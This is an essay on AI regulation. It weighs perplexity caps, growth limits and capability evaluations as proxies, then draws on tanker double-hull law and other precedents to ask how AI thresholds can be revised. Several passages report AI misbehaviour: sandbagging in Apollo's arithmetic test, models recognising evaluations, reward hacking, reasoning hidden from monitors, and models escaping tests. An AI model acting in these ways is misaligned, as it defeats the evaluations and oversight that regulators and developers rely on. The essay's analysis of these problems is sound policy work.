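| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased November model | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. Patel (2026), writing about research on smaller training decisions, also points out that two models with nearly identical loss can perform very differently on a task.

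Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). This is a serious problem for a cap, which is meant to set an upper bound, but it matters less for an entry test. A regulator could reasonably examine every model with a loss below some figure, provided it had another way to find models like o3.

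Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make their loss look worse than it is, for example by changing how they finish pretraining or by training the model for something other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company would give up little by raising it. But to lower a score on the capability index, the company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results.

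*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a model could get around a perplexity limit. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z. A smaller trick would be harder to notice. If a model assigns a probability of one in a billion to a word that makes up one token in 1,000, its average loss rises by about ln(10⁹) / 1,000, or 0.02. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then measure about 0.71 and satisfy a rule requiring a loss of at least 0.70.

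Larsen and his colleagues think auditors would probably catch the worst tricks by reading the training data and code, or by briefly retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities. Manheim considers pretraining loss harder to game than most alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages it. Auditors would find honest engineering choices harder to judge. For example, a company might have good reasons to predict several tokens at once, and an auditor would have to decide whether that counted as cheating.

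### Would a cap encourage less safe training?

If companies could not improve pretraining, they would have more reason to put a small pretrained model through much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the more dangerous kind of training. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to raise its score by bad means, much as OpenAI's racing program learned to drive in circles.

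Kaplan's evidence comes from automated safety audits of four Claude models that went through the same later training. Lower scores mean less misbehaviour, and the scores fell as the models' strength after pretraining rose: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Four models from one company cannot establish a general rule, and Fable 5.2 was the best of the four at noticing that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognised the audits.

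Lower loss could also make models harder to monitor. Companies monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out before answering, and OpenAI found that models with lower loss could do more without writing anything down. Kaplan accepts this, but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well. If he is right that lower loss is safer on balance, a perplexity cap would meet the fourth test, which compute thresholds have not met so far, because it would push companies away from a safer method. Nobody has tried such a cap, so this remains a prediction, and it comes from a company the cap would restrict.

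Larsen and colleagues accept many of the same weaknesses and still favour a cap. They think an imperfect limit would slow development and could be improved later, as long as an independent body judged compliance. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together, these would cover far more of the danger. But by the time a company can get the capability score, the trained model already exists and somebody could steal it.

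### Limiting how fast capability grows

The SAFE AI Act draft would instead let the government limit how fast AI capabilities, or the inputs to them, may grow, according to Hashim and colleagues. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes". A limit on growth does adapt in the sense that it sets no permanent ceiling, but officials would still have to choose what to measure.

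A capability ban or score cap would first need to specify which models it covers. Anthropic's best released model scored 9.5 points higher on the company's capability index in November 2026 (Fable 5.2) than in June (Fable 5), a rate of about 23 points a year. Using the company's best unreleased model for November raises the gain to 16.4 points, or about 39 a year. A limit that applied only to released models would miss the systems most likely to speed up AI research, since companies use those internally first.

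The normal rate of growth is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the public index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. A law that held growth to its "historical rate" could therefore mean the slower rate before that date or the faster one after it.

Measurement error would also make it hard for officials to enforce a limit on score gains from one quarter to the next, though they could enforce it over a year or two. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4. If each score could be off by 3 points in either direction, the difference between two independent scores could easily be off by 4. Under a limit of 10 points a year, a company could gain 2.5 points in a quarter, which is less than that error.

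Compute is easier to measure than capabilities. But if the law let companies double their training compute each year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third, a company could do the equivalent of six times as much training. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* describes a way to estimate how much progress came from compute and how much from better software. That estimate would be difficult to use as evidence against one company because it is statistical and based on many models.

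Unused progress can also build up while a limit is in force. Suppose researchers find ways to train models three times as efficiently during a one-year ban on training better models. When the ban ends, the first new model can use the whole gain, and anyone who steals the methods can use it sooner. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research into pretraining methods as well. They point out that most ways of slowing AI have some version of this problem, and that the extra time may still be worth having.

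A simpler version would have companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested. In late November Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. An auditor can check a waiting period with two dates and the records of who used the model, without measuring intelligence. But the wait would be the same for a slightly better model as for a very dangerous one.

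### Why a test of ability is also a proxy

Most of these substitutes depend on capability evaluations, which are also proxies. An evaluation measures what a model did on certain tasks with certain tools, but the law is meant to address what someone determined to misuse the model could do with it.

A model's score depends heavily on the tester's effort. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted that at the beginning of 2026, agents with simple prompts and tools would score 54% on a test of repairing real software, while the best agents would score 87%. The gap shows how much difference the researchers expected the software around a model to make. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes this surrounding software as a key factor in what the best systems can do.

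A cap would therefore give the company a reason to use the weaker set-up. If the limit on the software test were 60%, a company could pass honestly with simple tools and release the model, and a customer could then add better tools. A regulator would have to set a minimum level of effort for the test and keep raising it as new tools appeared.

Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% legitimately. A cap at 95% would therefore restrict almost no models, and one at 90% would barely distinguish among the models above it.

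A newer difficulty is that models often suspect they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves rather than what it can do. Good behaviour in such a test is therefore weak evidence of how the model will act elsewhere, although the model did not necessarily change its behaviour in all of those cases.

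Realistic tests help only partly. *Pacing will look great in most worlds* (Iyer, 2026) summarises OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reported signs of suspicion in 9.6% of test runs and 0.76% of the original real-world sessions. Those figures count only suspicion in the model's written reasoning, so they may be too low.

A model may deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities. In 2024 Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test, along with documents indicating that developers would remove some of its abilities if it scored well. It scored 34%, compared with 99% when the documents gave it a reason to do well. The experiment was artificial, but a legal cap on test scores would create a similar incentive, and future models' training data would probably include information about the cap.

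## How can an AI rule stay open to revision without being hollowed out?

Compute counts, capability scores and loss figures become less accurate as AI methods change, so a law that uses one of them will need revising. Oil tanker rules show how much the wording can matter. After the same accident, American and international lawmakers adopted the same safety measure, but only the international rule let owners of large ships propose an alternative.

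### Double hulls and a ship that nobody built

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The US Oil Pollution Act of August 1990 required tankers to have double hulls, which are two skins with an empty space between them, and gave owners of older ships until as late as 2015 to comply. The act, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), accepts an equivalent to a double hull only for vessels under 5,000 gross tons. For larger ships, it called for a study of alternatives within six months.

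In March 1992 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, added a double-hull requirement for tankers to MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. It also accepted the mid-deck tanker, which has a single bottom but an extra deck about halfway up its cargo tanks. If a rock tears the bottom open, water pressure pushes seawater in and keeps the oil from running out.

Suppose a tanker floats 20 metres deep and carries a 26-metre column of oil. Seawater weighs about 1.025 tonnes per cubic metre and the oil 0.9, so the pressures at the bottom, in tonnes per square metre, are

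sea: 20 × 1.025 = 20.5

oil in an undivided tank: 26 × 0.9 = 23.4

oil below a mid-deck: 13 × 0.9 = 11.7.

Oil flows out of the undivided tank until the column falls to 22.8 metres, a loss of about 12% of the cargo. The lower mid-deck tank takes in water and keeps most of its oil, although waves and tides can wash some out.

The National Research Council's *Tanker Spills* (1991) compared 17 designs and found none that was best in every accident. A double hull should spill nothing in a slow grounding that tears only the outer skin. The mid-deck design would spill a little in that accident, but could spill less than a double hull in a grounding fast enough to tear both skins. The council worried that a crack in the middle deck, or a crew's mistake with the valves, could make the ship perform like an ordinary single-bottomed tanker. Its committee disagreed over whether the mid-deck design was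 ready. The committee expected double hulls to prevent about half the oil spillage from American vessel accidents, for about one cent per gallon transported, but called the 1990 act, which Congress had passed before the committee reported, "only an interim step".

Whether two designs are equivalent depends on how officials weigh small spills against large ones. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Environmental Performance of Tanker Designs in Collision and Grounding* (2001), IMO chose a formula that would rate the mid-deck and the double hull as equal. The Coast Guard cared most about the chance of spilling nothing, which favours the double hull. Using a model, the board estimated that a spill of 50 million gallons does only about eight times as much environmental damage as one of 500,000. Suppose one design spills nothing in 19 groundings and 50 million gallons in the twentieth,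 while another spills 500,000 gallons in each of the 20. The second design spills a fifth as much oil but, by that estimate, does two and a half times as much damage.

The equivalence clause made no difference to what shipyards built. IMO approved the mid-deck and, in 1997, a Swedish variation on it, but by 2001 nobody had built either. The Transportation Research Board explains that most tankers might need to call at an American port at some time, so the American rule set the standard for the world. The United States had objected that a design should be proven before IMO accepted it. Maritime Reporter (1992) noted that no mid-deck tanker was then in operation or under construction. Few owners would pay to prove a design that might never be allowed into the largest market. The tanker owners' association warned of a "technological freeze" in Oil & Gas Journal's *Intertanko Promotes New Tanker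 Design*, and cited model tests in which its preferred mid-deck ship spilled almost six times less oil than a double hull. That figure comes from an interested party and applies to collisions, and it doesn't show that the freeze kept out a better ship.

The American rule had a clearer fault. It specified the ship's hull but not how well the ship had to prevent spills. The National Academies' *Design, Construction, Operation, and Maintenance of Double-Hull Vessels* estimated that double-hull tankers would have a sixth to a quarter as many spills as single-hull ones. But some builders saved money by leaving out the wall that divides the cargo tanks down the middle. These ships were legal, and their expected spills were about twice as large as those of ships with the wall. A performance rule that limited expected spillage would have exposed the problem at the design stage.

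An equivalence clause is of little use until officials say how they will judge equivalence. The Coast Guard told Congress in December 1992, nearly two years after the study was due, that it had found no equivalent to the double hull for groundings. It stated in its final rule, *Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (1995), that accepting another design would require amending the act. The Transportation Research Board read the act as more flexible, but the wording favours the Coast Guard's reading. The Coast Guard did not publish an index for comparing other designs with the double hull until 2005, according to Marine Link's *Performance Assessment of Alternative Tanker Designs* (2005).

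### Who may change an AI threshold?

AI laws and bills differ widely in their update powers.

| Rule | Who may change it | What they may change | Direction | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | The compute threshold, and added benchmarks | Up or down | No schedule; at least three months for objections, in most cases |
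| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Department of Homeland Security | Which companies and models the bill covers | Up or down | Within 90 days, then every year |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | An under secretary of commerce | Compute, revenue and spending thresholds | Up only | No schedule; needs public comment |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, with advice from a state agency | Who counts as a frontier developer, and which models count | Up or down | Yearly advice, then a new act |

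The EU's clause gives the Commission the most freedom to revise the threshold. The Commission can do so through a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Either can extend that period to six months. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. But the Commission has left the threshold at 10²⁵ since 2024.

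The Kill Switch bill leaves less to the agency's initiative. The U.S. House text requires the department to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year, considering the burden on small businesses, what the models can do and how their developers release them. But the department can't change the definition of a covered incident. If a court decided that the bill's exception for testing covers a model that escapes from a test, the department could not close that gap by rule.

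The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes a power to "increase, by rule" the thresholds so that they reach the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. Raising the 10²⁶ threshold would help if it covered too many harmless models as training runs grew. It would not bring in a dangerous model below the threshold, where most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models probably are.

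California considered a quicker way to revise its rule but dropped it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power, along with a requirement for independent audits, to meet opponents' concerns. They replaced the attorney general's power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first of which are due by January 1, 2027.

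If the legislature acted on the first recommendations in 2027, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations when SB 53 took effect would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ by then. The California Legislature foresaw something like this, finding in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

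### How other ways of revising rules have worked

A sunset clause forces a decision by ending the rule unless somebody renews it. The fees that drug companies pay for FDA reviews have expired every five years since 1992, and Congress has renewed them every time, usually adjusting the agency's targets as well. Without the fees, the FDA would lose reviewers and companies would face slower reviews, so both want the renewal to pass.

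The federal programme that protected dangerous chemical sites against terrorists also had a sunset clause. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend the programme, but one senator blocked a quick vote and it lapsed. It had covered more than 3,000 sites, and nobody had shown that they no longer needed protection. A sunset clause therefore puts pressure on whoever would lose most if the rule lapsed. For an AI safety duty, that may be the public rather than the companies.

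A required review keeps the rule in force while officials reconsider it. EPA must review its list of dangerous chemicals every five years, and the list has mostly become shorter. Its limits on fine particles in the air, also due for review every five years, have a better record. EPA set the first limits in 1997, then cut the daily limit from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre in 2006, and the annual limit from 15 to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024.

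Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen discussed the particle limits in a 2010 survey of American safety and environmental rules. They looked for "planned adaptation", in which a programme commits to revising its rules and produces the knowledge needed to do so. They found few examples. For particles, the government paid for health research, an independent group reanalysed the most important studies, and a scientific panel advised on each review. The Clean Air Act also requires the limits to protect public health but doesn't set the number. EPA still missed deadlines until campaigners sued, and in November 2025, under a new administration, it asked a court to throw out the 2024 limit.

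Some of the knowledge needed to revise a rule comes from accidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but writes no rules, and it reports that regulators and companies have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. Its findings do not always shape the law. In February 2009 a Colgan Air plane crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The board blamed the captain's response to a warning that the plane was about to stall. Congress then required new airline co-pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience, with some exceptions. Flying time was easy to count, but both pilots had well over 1,500 hours, so the requirement would not have kept either of them from flying the plane.

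The Chemical Safety Board had even less success with OSHA after its 2002 study. An AI accident board would still be valuable, because most of what the public knows about this summer's break-ins comes from the companies involved. It could establish whether a model escaped because it was unusually capable or because somebody had misconfigured the test, and these two causes require different rules.

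A regulatory sandbox produces evidence before a product is widely available by letting a company try it on a limited number of customers under supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. Britain's financial regulator opened an influential one in 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found in 2020 that companies that entered it raised about 15% more capital over the next two years than comparable companies that didn't. This shows that investors liked the sandbox, but it doesn't show that customers were safer or that the regulator wrote better rules. A sandbox suits a hiring tool, whose mistakes officials can limit and correct, better than it suits a model that can break out of its test environment.

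Another approach is to set a safety goal and make the developer argue in writing, with evidence, that it has met the goal. Engineers call this argument a safety case. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms in 1992, after the 1988 Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people and a public inquiry recommended them. An operator can change its equipment without waiting for a new law, as long as it can still defend its safety case.

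Safety cases fail when nobody challenges the argument they make. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The plane had a safety case, but in his official review Charles Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Safety cases would suit AI developers, whose methods change quickly, but only if someone outside the company has the skill and authority to reject a bad one.

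### What can be revised can be weakened

Any power to update a rule can also help people who want less protection. The EU's recent changes to the AI Act are a good test of how serious this problem is. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. It would delay the AI Act's duties on high-risk uses such as hiring. Most of those duties were due to start in August 2026. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply with the act were not ready.

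In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser report that commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the Commission's proposal, and that campaign groups feared losing protections they had worked hard to win. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that changing a rule after learning more is "a crucial feature" of regulation. They are right in general, but it matters whether the change came from learning or from pressure. The late standards were a real problem, since companies would have had to guess what compliance meant. However, the Commission published its proposal without the full impact assessment that normally accompanies a major change, which made it harder for outsiders to judge how much delay the problem justified.

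In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the duties until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In the same revision, they agreed to ban AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models started on time in August 2026.

The Commission didn't use its update power for any of this. It asked the legislature to amend the act, which it could have done even without that power. Denying an agency the power to change a number therefore doesn't protect the number from a government that wants to weaken the law. It mostly prevents small technical corrections that nobody would spend months negotiating.

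Some American laws more directly prevent an agency from weakening its own rules. The Department of Energy may tighten efficiency standards for household appliances but may not loosen them. In 2001 it adopted a stricter standard for air conditioners, which the next administration replaced with a weaker one. A federal appeals court restored the strict standard in 2004. The same approach would work badly for a compute threshold, which could fall but never rise. If officials lowered it too far, small developers of harmless models would stay covered until Congress changed the law.

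The Great American AI Act, the June draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, took another approach to limiting the damage. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models, but only for three years, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Most sunset clauses threaten the safety rule itself, but this one would end the freedom from differing state laws that AI companies want. Companies would have to ask Congress for an extension, and legislators who wanted stronger federal rules could demand them in return, much as environmental groups did in the 1996 pesticide reform.

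That bargain depends on Congress letting the ban on state laws expire. In 1998 Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. It extended that ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Even a three-year ban on state AI laws would hurt states if the federal rules turned out to be weak. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) reports that states could neither pass nor enforce laws that specifically regulate model development, and that the effect would likely be greatest on frontier laws such as California's SB 53. California's agency could keep recommending better definitions, but the state could not apply them. Federal officials would not have to make their first recommendations on definitions until January 2028.

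The July text of FRONTIER also overrode state laws on frontier AI, and the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan mentions no end date. By comparison, the three-year limit was a real safeguard. Trahan's later revision left stronger state laws in place, so it no longer needed a time limit.

### Uncertainty and small agencies

A rule that changes often is harder to plan around. Under the Kill Switch bill, a company could start training a model in November that the bill didn't cover and find in January that a new definition included it. Large companies can keep lawyers ready for this, but a startup may put off the project or stay far below the threshold. Shipowners had more reason for caution, since a tanker has to make money for decades. AI models become outdated much faster, so AI companies should be able to cope with more frequent changes if they get reasonable notice.

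Vague wording causes uncertainty even if the rule never changes. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that no existing law uses the Great American AI Act's phrase "specifically regulating" to decide which state laws it overrides. Nobody can be sure how courts would apply the phrase, and the courts might take much of the three years to decide.

Bullock nevertheless considers the draft the best federal framework proposed by then, mainly because it would build an agency able to write detailed rules. California has no such agency to enforce its law, SB 53. According to Bullock, xAI complies by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in cursory terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois's legislature passed a bill requiring audits, but he doubts that the state can run a complicated auditing programme for out-of-state technology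 companies. The federal draft would authorise $100 million a year for this work from 2027 to 2029, although Congress would still have to provide the money.

Judging equivalence takes expertise. To demonstrate its method for comparing ships, the Transportation Research Board simulated 80,000 accidents and modelled 11,200 oil spills. It could compare only single and double hulls, because nobody had supplied an alternative design in enough detail. It therefore recommended that anyone proposing a new design submit complete plans and an analysis of how the ship would perform in accidents. The applicant then does much of the work, but the agency still needs people who can find weaknesses in the analysis. An agency without them will tend either to refuse everything or to accept whatever the company submits.

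### One threshold clause, redrafted

A more flexible version of the threshold clause in the July text of the FRONTIER Act might read:

> (a) A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or reaches a score set by the agency on capability evaluations.
>
> (b) The agency must decide every year whether to raise, lower or replace either measure. It may change a measure only to identify more accurately the models that could contribute to a catastrophe.
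>
> (c) At least 60 days before adopting a change, the agency must publish its evidence, an estimate of which models the change would add or remove, and the advice of an independent scientific panel. It may withhold details that would help an attacker, but must show them to the panel.
>
> (d) A developer may replace a required safety method with another that protects the public at least as well. The agency must publish in advance how it will judge this, decide each application within 120 days and publish its evidence. It may allow a limited trial of a promising method. Any developer may use a method the agency has accepted.
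>
> (e) A change to a measure takes effect six months after adoption. In an emergency, the agency may lower a threshold immediately, for up to 180 days, while it prepares the evidence.

Paragraph (a) keeps compute as a measure and adds a score to catch capable models that needed less of it. Paragraph (b) follows the air-pollution law in fixing the aim while letting the agency revise the number. It also lets the agency decide that no change is needed, which avoids the yearly rewriting in the Kill Switch bill. Under (c), an administration that wanted to exempt companies it favoured would have to say publicly which models it was exempting and why. The limited trials in (d) are meant to avoid the mid-deck problem, where a design couldn't be proved because nobody would build it.

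The redraft would give developers somewhat less certainty. They can calculate training compute in advance, but they would not know a model's score until they had trained it. Using the score would also bring back the difficulties of capability evaluations, including weak test set-ups and models that deliberately do badly.

It is also slow. The 60 days and six months add up to about eight months, during which the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 2.1 if it falls threefold a year, or 4.6 if tenfold. The emergency power covers sudden dangers but not gradual change. Requiring evidence for every change makes the rule harder to weaken but also harder to strengthen, because a company that dislikes a lower threshold can challenge the published evidence in court. An administration could still appoint a compliant panel, and Congress could postpone the whole law.

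The agency would need more staff to administer the clause than to enforce a fixed number. If it received 30 applications a year under (d), and each took two specialists four months, it would need 20 specialists for that work alone. With only five, it would fall further behind every year, and developers would have to keep using the required method while they waited.
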